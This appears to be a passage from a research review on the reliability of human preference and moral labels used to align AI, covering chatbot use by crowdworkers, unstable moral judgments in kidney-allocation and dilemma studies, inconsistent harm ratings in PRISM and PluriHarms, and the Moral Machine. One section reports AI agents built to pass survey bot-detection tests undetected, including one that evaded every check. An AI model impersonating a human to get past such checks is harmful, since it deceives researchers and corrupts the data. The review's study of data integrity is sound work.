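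Two other claims about contamination rest on weaker evidence. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, ran a reaction-time experiment with 39 Prolific participants and suspected several of being bots. Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses and drift over a session, but the suspected participants' times looked more like random numbers from a bell curve. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar task done offline by people, and concluded that the suspicions were unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but they maintained their general warning and provided videos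 of AI-built bots performing three such tasks. The dispute is a reason to be cautious about removing annotators because their behaviour looks mechanical.

Westwood and Frederick (2026) answered the original letter with an audit of one platform, and in their title they called AI contamination "real and substantial". They checked typing speed and pasting for signs of AI use, which mostly reveals people who use chatbots for written answers. Rothschild and colleagues object that the audit came without its questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis code. They add that Westwood and Frederick apparently took none of the usual steps to discourage chatbot use, which would inflate the measured rate of AI use. Both criticisms are fair, though many surveys and labelling projects don't take those steps either.

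For now, careless and dishonest people probably do more damage than agents. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human participants between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of agents or chatbot help. Companies that run their own panels did best, and marketplaces that pass on participants from elsewhere did worst. Prolific is in the best-performing group, so it has an interest in this finding too. But Westwood has also said that people rushing to get the reward are probably still the most common source of fraud.

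Surveys that recruit through an open link are more exposed to AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised on social media and through professional groups in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had produced most of the new ones.

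The cost of running AI agents helps protect the panels. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could take their survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise against them. But that agent took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Tchernichovski and Jacoby find little reassurance in this because AI prices have been falling fast. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now but expects the capability to keep improving.

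Cheating earns more on a labelling project than on a one-dollar survey. At $40 an hour, a task that takes 22.5 minutes pays $15, more than twice what the undetected agent cost. Annotators who stay for months also learn how the checks work. But a vendor that manages its own staff can watch them more closely than a panel watches strangers. The rates measured on survey panels could therefore overstate or understate the rate in a particular labelling team.

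### What chatbot answers do to moral labels

Random clicking lowers inter-annotator agreement, so a developer who monitors agreement has some chance of noticing it. Chatbot answers tend to resemble one another, so they can raise agreement. In Xu and Malkin's study, the written answers of flagged participants had an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.35 for the rest. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries they attributed to chatbots were also more alike, though those summaries kept more of the essential keywords. These results concern wording, and similar paragraphs can reach opposite verdicts. But when many annotators put the same moral question to the same model, they will often get the same verdict too.

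In the earlier example of the manager who wants a legal way to avoid hiring women, suppose 60% of annotators sincerely prefer Reply A, which objects on moral grounds, and 40% prefer the neutral Reply B. Two random annotators will agree 52% of the time. If 30% of annotators instead submit the choice of a chatbot that always picks A, the share for A rises to 72% and agreement to 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between the replies more than doubles, from 0.4 to 0.9. To the developer, the dataset would look more reliable and the moral question more settled.

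If the chatbot always picks B instead, A's share drops to 42% and B becomes the majority's choice. Agreement is then 51%, almost the same as before, so no one could tell from it that the verdict had changed. A dissenting chatbot can therefore change the result on contested questions without being noticed, though it would noticeably lower agreement on a question where people are nearly unanimous.

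Chatbot answers introduce directional error, so hiring more people from the same pool does not reduce it. If 30 of 100 annotators submit one chatbot's choices, they count as a single contributor who supplied 30% of the labels, and the effective number of contributors falls from 100 to about 10. Even at 8%, the rate Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, the effective number falls to 64.

The direction of the error depends on the model. Westwood's program answered a questionnaire about wanting to see society thrown into chaos while playing 300 different characters, and it never endorsed two of the items. Westwood attributes this partly to safety training, which discourages models from approving of antisocial behaviour. Without any political instruction, the program also favoured the Democratic candidate for 2028 by 56% to 38%, although its characters included only slightly more Democrats than Republicans.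 Rilla and colleagues warn that chatbot answers lean towards the norms of Western, educated and wealthy societies. If an annotator in Manila relies on a chatbot, the dataset may label a judgment as Filipino when it was shaped more by American text than by the annotator's own views.

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed, and removing those who failed brought the MTurk average close to that of people tested in person. The researchers conclude that AI responses inflated the ratings. However, people who use AI for surveys would presumably defend the practice if asked, so some of the removed ratings may have been sincere.

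The error can also persist from one model to the next. Suppose the developer trains a new model on the labels in which B won, and annotators start consulting that model. If it always picks the reply that won last time, B will win every later round, even though 60% of people still prefer A. In this simplified case, a 60% majority loses once chatbots supply more than a sixth of the labels. If they supply 8%, only majorities smaller than about 54% lose. The bias persists because the model always gives the same answer. A model that varied its choices in proportion to its training labels would gradually lose the bias, since most labels in every round would still come from people.

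Developers who use AI feedback deliberately train on a model's moral judgments, and can compare them with human judgments to see where the model goes wrong. That comparison is less reliable when crowdworkers use chatbots without disclosing it. If a model agrees with people on 80% of moral choices, and 30% of the supposedly human labels come from the same model, the measured agreement will be 86%. Agreement would be overstated most on the subjects where the model and the public disagree most.

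## Kidney allocation and the same question asked again

An annotator who reads carefully and answers honestly, without a chatbot's help, may still answer the same moral question differently a few days later. This is called response instability. Developers usually ask an annotator about each item only once, so the stored label reflects what the person thought that day. If the person has since changed their mind, the developer may want the model to learn the new view. If their view is the same and their answers vary around it, the developer would rather average out the variation.

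In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They wanted to measure how often people's answers change and how this affects a model trained on them.

### Two patients and one kidney

The researchers recruited participants through Qualtrics and showed them eight facts about each patient: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work after the transplant, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers planned five sessions, which came about two days apart.

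Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognize, the facts were reordered and the patients sometimes switched sides. In the two easiest comparisons, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In a harder one, Patient A was obese and had no children. Patient B was of normal weight and had three children, but had a drink a day and had two convictions for violent crimes. The patients were otherwise identical. In the last two comparisons, four facts favoured each patient.

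Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the case, these participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. A rate of 20% is high, because even someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would score only about 34% on this measure. Their more frequent answer would come up about two-thirds of the time by chance.

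Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by a single annotator. If moral comparisons are labeled the same way and are as hard as the hardest kidney cases, up to one label in five will be the opposite of the annotator's usual answer.

Keswani and colleagues used two measures of consistency. Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated question. Model stability measures whether the person kept deciding in the same way. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. They then used the models from two sessions to choose a patient from each of 10,000 random pairs and calculated how often the models agreed, corrected for chance.

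Suppose a participant favours whoever has more children in the first session and whoever has waited longer in the third. In one of the easy cases, Patient B has two children and has waited seven years, while Patient A has none and has waited one year, so B wins under both rules. If the participant slips once and picks B on five of six showings, response stability for this case is 83%. But on random pairs the two rules would agree only about half the time, as they would by chance, so model stability would be close to zero. If the models had agreed on 75% of pairs, model stability would be (75 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.5.

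### Four types of participant

The researchers divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Model of how they decide | People | What they did over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts from the start, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it |
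| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many facts in every session |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed the most facts and changed their weights most |

"Unstable" here only means less stable than half the sample. Some of the contrast may also come from the method, because random answers spread the estimated weights over many facts and make the models from two sessions differ. A participant who often guessed would therefore look like one who weighed many considerations and kept revising them. The unstable group in the last row also answered faster than the group above it, which fits guessing at least as well as deliberation. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's weights moved steadily further from where they began, but they calculated this by adding up the changes between sessions, a total that can only rise.

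The researchers then trained models to predict participants' choices and tested them on held-back answers. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. It made more errors than the individual models in all four groups, but the gap between the least and most stable groups was only 5 points. The pooled model also did slightly worse on the most stable group than on the two middle groups. Keswani and colleagues think this is because it was trained on the whole population's answers, and someone who follows a simple rule of their own can be perfectly consistent but still answer differently from most people.

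The 16 points somewhat overstate how badly the models learned unstable people's values. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time, because the test answers vary as much as the training answers do.

The errors also grew over time, which is better evidence that some people's views really changed, because random variation alone would make a model as wrong the next day as a week later. In the least stable group, errors rose significantly with distance from the training session in three of four tests. Growing fatigue could have the same effect, though, by making later answers noisier.

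### Why attention checks miss unstable answers

The attention checks in this study were very easy. One patient would gain years of life from the kidney, and the other would gain none and was certain to reject it. Someone who clicked at random would pass all six checks in three sessions less than 2% of the time. But passing doesn't rule out occasional lapses. Someone who guessed on one comparison in five and read the rest would pass all six about half the time, and the guesses alone would make them depart from their usual answer in 10% of comparisons.

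Such lapses explain only part of the result. If people guessed equally often on every case, their answers would be equally unstable on easy and hard ones, so lapses can account for no more than the roughly 6% instability found in the easiest cases. The rest appeared only in harder cases. Answers were also less stable among people whose choices seemed to depend on more facts, and slightly less stable when people took longer to decide. Careless clicking is usually fast, so it is unlikely to explain the instability of slower answers.

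Some of the same researchers found the same link between slow answers and changed ones in an earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Much smaller groups of people answered questions in up to ten sessions, and their answers to controversial cases changed 10% to 18% of the time. The researchers consider indifference as one explanation. A participant who thinks two patients equally deserving still has to pick one, and can pick the other next time without having changed their mind or made a mistake.

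Answers also change when people can decline to take a side, so indifference probably isn't the whole explanation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave Prolific participants, mostly British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Participants rated each on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. When 288 of them rated the same dilemmas again a week later, an average of 14% had switched sides per dilemma. The figure was 8% for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for organs and 20% for someone who could divert poison gas from five workers to one. People who switched moved an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so many went from a fairly firm view to its opposite.

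These participants had passed a harder attention check than the one in the kidney study. It read like another dilemma but ended by telling people which answer to select. The study excluded the 19% of second-round participants who failed it. Among the rest, switching was spread across many people rather than concentrated in a careless few. About 46% never switched, and 33% switched on one dilemma. If everyone had the same 14% chance of switching on each dilemma, those figures would have been fairly similar, at about 40% each.

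A developer therefore can't get rid of instability by removing a few bad annotators. Removing everyone who contradicts themselves could even bias the data in one direction. In the kidney study, the people who didn't contradict themselves were those who relied on few facts, so a model trained on their answers might learn to ignore considerations that most people care about.

### Changing one's mind or answering noisily

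Keswani and colleagues ask what a model should learn when a person's answers change: the earlier answer, the later one, an average, or none of these. The right choice depends on why the answers changed.

A participant might weigh children, waiting time, crimes and life expectancy in the first session, but only life expectancy in the fifth. If the participant was tired after nearly two hours of comparing patients and wanted a shortcut, the first session is the better guide. The fifth is better if making the comparisons led the participant to conclude that only life expectancy should count. The recorded choices could be identical in both cases. Some training methods give recent choices more weight and others tolerate random errors, but a developer needs to know why the choices changed before deciding which kind to use.

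Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change of mind based on reasons should last, so they had 241 people rate the dilemmas a third time, another week later. They found that people who had changed their ratings once were more likely to change them again, and concluded that changes "did not generally persist".

That wording is too strong. In Rehren (2020), *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a thesis that uses the same data, people who had already switched sides on a dilemma had 7.6 times the odds of switching again between the second and third rounds. Since 14% switched the first time and 12% the second, roughly two in five of the first switches must have been undone a week later, and the rest were not.

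But random variation would produce nearly as many switches that seem to last. If people's answers vary at random around a fixed view, and someone's first two answers differ, the third is equally likely to match either, so half of all switches would be undone. If every switch were a lasting change of mind, none would be undone. Two in five were undone, so as a rough estimate, about four-fifths of the switches were noise and one-fifth were lasting changes.

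Asking people whether they had changed their minds was less useful. About 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their view of at least one. They made 19% of the switches between the first two rounds, so they switched only slightly more often than the others. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would switch either.

Self-reports in the kidney study had a related problem. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, and the most consistent of them named more facts than their choices seemed to depend on. They may have overlooked how simple their rule was, or listed what they thought ought to matter. Keswani and colleagues still argue that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Some of the same researchers had already interviewed people about such decisions for *Can AI Model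 the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which questions whether people have stable moral preferences for a model to learn. Reasons would be most useful if people gave them with each choice, because a developer could then see whether a changed answer came with a new argument.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read as they compared two chatbot replies. Annotators who agreed with one another were more likely to re-read the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the replies. Going back and forth suggests indecision rather than carelessness, though the annotator's final choice looks the same in either case.

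A change that moves a whole group in one direction is also unlikely to be noise, because random variation would scatter the answers. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences. A developer can't use this test to decide which of one annotator's two answers to keep, because it works only for groups.

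The kidney study showed each case twice within a session and again in later sessions, but its main measure, response stability, combines the two kinds of repeat. Separating them would allow a further test. Few people revise their values within 22 minutes, so contradictions within a session are mostly noise or indifference. If answers changed much more often between sessions than within them, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much people's views, or at least their moods, had changed.

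### How far the kidney results apply to other moral labels

The analysis included fewer than a third of the people who started the kidney study, and only 132 completed all five sessions. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so answers from the full pool were probably less stable than those analyzed. Some participants may also have recognized a repeated case and copied their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were. But the choices were hypothetical, and people might be more consistent if a real patient's life depended on them.

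The participants were also laypeople, and doctors who make such decisions regularly may have firmer views. This matters a great deal to a hospital that wants software to help allocate organs, but less to a chatbot developer, since many chatbot annotators are laypeople too. The form of the question is a bigger difference. Each kidney patient was described by eight short facts, whereas chatbot replies can run to several paragraphs and differ in many ways. Answers about chatbots may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time.

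The three studies of moral stability are not fully independent, since the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote all of them, and OpenAI helped fund the 2025 kidney study. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite an earlier experiment by other researchers that found the same correlation of 0.66 (1 would mean perfect consistency) between people's answers to such dilemmas in two sessions.

Keswani and colleagues followed people for days and expect larger changes over longer periods. Rehren's thesis gives some reason to doubt that the changes would be much larger. It includes data from 127 people who answered a questionnaire of general moral statements three times over about three and a half years. Depending on the type of statement, 13% to 20% switched sides over the first two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. For the sacrificial dilemmas, the figures were 14% and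 12% after a single week. The comparison is loose because the questions were different. But if people's moral views drifted steadily, far more of them should have switched over years than over a week. Most of the instability seems to appear within days, which suggests it comes mainly from how people answer on a given occasion.

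## Harm ratings from inconsistent annotators

The kidney study measured how often people change their answers about hypothetical patients. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets built for alignment research. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' preferences without first checking that those preferences exist. They also report that inconsistent annotators are more lenient about harm. If so, removing them would make the labels stricter.

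### Two datasets of ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, and 1,396 of them chatted with language models. The researchers asked each participant to choose topics for six conversations, two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which wrote two replies at each turn for the participant to score. Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how the choice of participants changes which models rank highest.

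For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans on Prolific rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot. Annotators imagined that the chatbot gave a helpful and accurate answer, then rated the harm from 0 to 100. The example of a 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of a 100 was a question about trafficking children. A language model had written versions of each request that ranged from harmless to plainly harmful, and the researchers chose mostly from the middle of that range. They excluded eight other people who failed an attention check.

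### Counting contradictions

To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. Two prompts rated by the same annotator counted as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. The two ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

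By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Some of the contradictions were extreme. In PRISM, a reply to "Hello" that offered a greeting and help was scored 10, 50 and 100 by the same annotator. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

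Both rates also include differences that aren't contradictions. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's replies were different, and people are supposed to score different replies differently. The prompt, reply and model were all the same in only 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical replies received similar scores, so these 44 cases don't give a rate.

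An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, which probably has the same problem. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, most of which opened with three or four replies, so pairing the replies within each opening would give roughly 40,000 pairs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that one person's ratings of the replies to a single opening message typically spanned 52 points. Most of the 55% are therefore probably cases where someone liked one model's reply better than another's.

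In PluriHarms, only seven pairs of requests were similar enough to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs were the same request in different words and that the other four each had one worse request. The last column of the table shows how many annotators gave the two requests in an equivalent pair ratings more than 30 points apart, or rated the worse request more than 15 points below the other.

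| Requests | Expected ratings | Average ratings | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | Equal | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Equal | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Winning the trust of under-12s, or of teenagers, online | First higher | 86 and 80 | 3% |
| A school's records of grades, or of wider personal details | Second higher | 28 and 51 | 7% |
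| Cruelty to a cat, mild or graphic | Second higher | 68 and 74 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury, with or without a stated wish to avoid the risks | Second higher | 63 and 68 | 11% |

In the detailed results, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from annotators who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. Under the stricter rules in the table, 78 of the 673 comparisons (12%) were inconsistent.

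Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that even these 78 depend on one researcher's view of which requests were equivalent or worse. They treat a stated wish to avoid risks as a reason to rate a self-injury request lower. Yet they call two app requests equivalent when one specifies finding weaknesses without exploiting them and the other asks for detailed steps with no such limit. An annotator who applied the researchers' principle would rate the second request higher. The self-injury pair is debatable too, since someone who writes "I want to understand the risks" may seem more likely to be in danger than someone who asks in general terms.

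The researchers also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of equivalent requests and found that two of them (about 13%) gave ratings that differed by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the average shift of 17.7 points they report for the same pairs. If the other 13 moved by less than 15 points, nearly all of them must have moved by almost that much in the same direction.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent answer

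The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he reported that on many policy issues, many people's answers to the same question at different times were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the answers change a lot when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

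In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, constructed preferences. People often have no existing ranking of the options, so when asked, they build one from whatever considerations come to mind. This is how rewording the disease problem can change people's choices even when the numbers stay the same. A constructed preference may be sincere at the time, but the same person can form a different one if the question is reworded or asked on another day.

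Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories and recommend a different treatment for each of the four. They then sorted the 44 PRISM cases.

| Category | What the answer reflects | Recommended treatment | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only the need to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution | 14 |
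| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or its criteria | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | Use it for training | 1 |

The researchers put the "Hello" ratings in the first category because they could think of no preference that would explain them. One annotator gave 87 and 54 to a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The measurement artifacts included a reply that only repeated the user's message but once received a 91. In the only case classed as a genuine preference, one annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement with a political statement about insurrection.

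Finding only one such case doesn't mean genuine preferences are rare in PRISM, because the researchers sorted only cases in which people had contradicted themselves. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content. Another 18 were greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and a developer could delete every greeting from a dataset without losing any moral information.

Repeating questions will not expose every artifact. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Both can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups use a criterion.

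Many of the repeated ratings in PRISM were probably made within seconds of each other, whereas Converse waited months before asking people the same question again. After the opening turn, participants scored two replies from the same model, which can easily answer "thank you" twice in the same words. Several of the published examples clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Someone who scores two identical replies side by side as 100 and 50 may have moved the slider carelessly or assumed they were supposed to find a difference, and probably did not change their mind between ratings. Kirk and colleagues warn that the scale adds some noise to each person's ratings. The "Hello" case is harder to explain this way, because at most two of its three identical replies could have appeared together.

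### Inattention and richer models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the obvious alternative explanation, that the PluriHarms annotators were careless. They report that the annotators had passed attention checks and gave average ratings of 92 to three plainly harmful requests and 7 to three harmless ones. In their view, careless people would have made mistakes on these requests too, not only on reworded ones.

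The Goldman Sachs pair supports this reply better. Only 5% of annotators gave those two requests very different ratings. As with the easiest kidney cases, that is roughly the most that evenly spread lapses could explain, and it is well below the 22% and 24% on the other equivalent pairs. But people may still have skimmed more when a request was technical. Few annotators know what boron does in a reactor, and someone who doesn't may react to a word such as "alarms" instead.

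For PRISM, the researchers report that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes, while those of value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. They say inattention would not produce this pattern. But they used content type to help assign these categories, so their method partly produced the pattern.

Another objection is that a developer could keep all the ratings and replace the Bradley-Terry formula with one that also allows for non-random variation. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic but reply that the errors are systematic, so the new formula would need to represent them explicitly. Developers could use behavioural research to decide which patterns of error to include.

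Their data support this for the reactor requests but not for the app requests. Changing the wording of the reactor request lowered the average rating by 15 points, a directional error. On the app requests, more than a fifth of annotators gave two ratings over 30 points apart, yet the averages differed by only one point because the inconsistencies went in both directions and cancelled out. A developer with 100 ratings per request would need to worry only about the reactor wording, but one with a single rating per request could get a badly wrong score in either case.

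### Why inconsistent annotators looked lenient

The link between inconsistency and leniency is based on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated the variance, or spread, of the ratings. They then divided it by the variance expected from the same number of requests drawn at random from everything that person had rated. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that their ratings varied about as much within the theme as they did overall.

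The half of the annotators with higher ratios rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Across individuals, the ratio and the average harm rating had a strong negative correlation (−0.65). Because inconsistency goes together with permissive judgments, the researchers conclude that it is not random noise.

But an annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Suppose one annotator rates every request about crime near 80 and every request about privacy near 30. Their ratio will be close to 0. Another annotator gives 10 to a question about how locks work and 90 to a request for a silent way to break into a house, and makes similar distinctions within every theme. Their ratio will be close to 1, though they have read more carefully than the first annotator. The ratio therefore makes people who judge by topic look more consistent. PluriHarms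 makes this problem worse because, by design, its requests on each subject vary in how harmful they are.

The rating scale could also create a link between leniency and inconsistency. Under the 15-point rule, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. One appendix addresses this by setting the threshold at one standard deviation of each person's own differences, and 31% of the PluriHarms pairs still count as inconsistent. But if the differences follow a bell curve, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation for any annotator, however consistent, so this check is not very informative.

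The ratio works better for annotators who use a narrow range of the scale, because it compares each person's variance within themes with their overall variance. Someone who uses only the top of the scale will have a small variance on both measures.

A link could still remain. Suppose two annotators rank all 150 requests in the same order and rate each one either 0 or 100. The strict annotator gives 100 to 80% of the requests and the lenient one to 20%, so their overall variances are equal. In a theme with ten serious requests, the strict annotator gives 100 to all ten, so the ratio of variance within the theme to overall variance is 0. The lenient one gives 100 to five of them, so the ratio is about 1.7, even though neither annotator has been inconsistent.

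The result would be reversed in a theme of mild requests, so the effect on the averages depends on whether the themes contain mostly serious requests. They may well, since the models were used to find themes of harm, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report this. In their statistical model, the ratio also varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), so it depends more on which requests a theme contains than on who rates them.

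Random clicking is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 13 points. If a careful annotator would average 70, answering half the requests at random would lower that by only 10 points. The lenient half probably did hold more lenient views. Researchers could test whether they were also less sure of those views by having the same people rate the same requests again a week later.

### What filtering would change

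To estimate the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a small labelling project. For each request, they repeatedly drew five annotators from the full group, the half with low ratios, or the half with high ratios. They then took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. According to their main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

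The paper's appendix supports a figure smaller than 18.6%. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the label changed for 17 of the 150 requests when only the low-ratio half voted, and for 11 when only the high-ratio half did. Keeping only the low-ratio half therefore changed 11% of the labels. Adding the two counts gives 28, or about 18.6% of 150. That is a reasonable estimate of how often the two halves would reach opposite verdicts, but it overstates the effect of filtering, which replaces the whole group with one half.

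Removing half the annotators at random would also change some labels, but the researchers don't report how many. If the share of people who call a request harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the 150 requests, random removal would change about six labels. It would change more if many requests divided people nearly equally. PluriHarms contains unusually many borderline requests, so filtering would probably change fewer labels in a dataset with more clear-cut ones.

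The filtering could remove many people with sincere and stable views. An annotator who thinks adults should be free to ask about drugs, weapons and hacking may rate most such requests low and a few very high, which produces a low average and a wide spread within themes. Removing this person would suit a developer who wants annotators to apply a strict company policy, but not one who wants to know what the public considers harmful.

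Li and colleagues found that annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings, though such traits explained only about 2% of the variation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted an annotator's ratings to within about 20 points on average when given 100 of that person's other ratings, and to within about 25 when given the group's averages instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning which part of the scale a person uses. Still, the model could not have learned anything useful from the 100 ratings if people had produced them at random.

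The ratio had no clear connection with age, race, education, income, politics, religion or personality. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers cannot screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, and that these traits may have small effects but not moderate ones. However, a sample of 97 annotators is too small to rule out moderate effects. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, about half the typical difference between annotators, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the traits really are unrelated to the ratio, a developer who filters annotators by it would be left with a group that looks just as diverse, and a demographic report would not reveal that many lenient annotators had been removed.

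Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model. Anyone who tests this will have to choose whose ratings count as correct. A reward model trained on the low-ratio half will probably predict that half's ratings better because it learned from them. A fairer test would use new ratings from all annotators, including those whose earlier ratings the developer removed.

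## The Moral Machine and its volunteers

Li and colleagues collected their harm ratings from 100 paid annotators. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known attempt to crowdsource moral judgments for machines, gathered 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Its website let anyone choose whom a self-driving car should kill. With that many answers, random error nearly disappears, so any faults in the results come from who answered and how the site presented the choices.

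### Thirteen dilemmas about a car without brakes

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either way it would kill a group of one to five characters and spare another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred and could not decline to choose.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, high or low social status, fit or overweight, and women or men. The software generated the last dilemma at random. It also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

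Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate each one's influence separately. They used the average marginal component effect, which is the probability that visitors spared a group with some feature minus the probability that they spared a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age, the effect was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add to 1, and an effect of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

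Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally. Their preference for staying on course was weak (0.06, or about 53% against 47%).

These averages don't show how many people hold a view. If a quarter of visitors always spared the older group and the rest never did, the effect of age would be about 0.5. The effect would also be about 0.5 if every visitor spared the younger group except in the quarter of dilemmas where that group was crossing illegally.

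The averages also depend on which dilemmas the designers include, even if visitors' answers stay the same. Late in the project, the researchers added dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving these dilemmas equal weight would have halved the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and left the effect of numbers unchanged. The effect of age would have fallen to about 0.25, and saving more lives would have replaced saving humans as the strongest preference.

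### Who visited, and what weighting can repair

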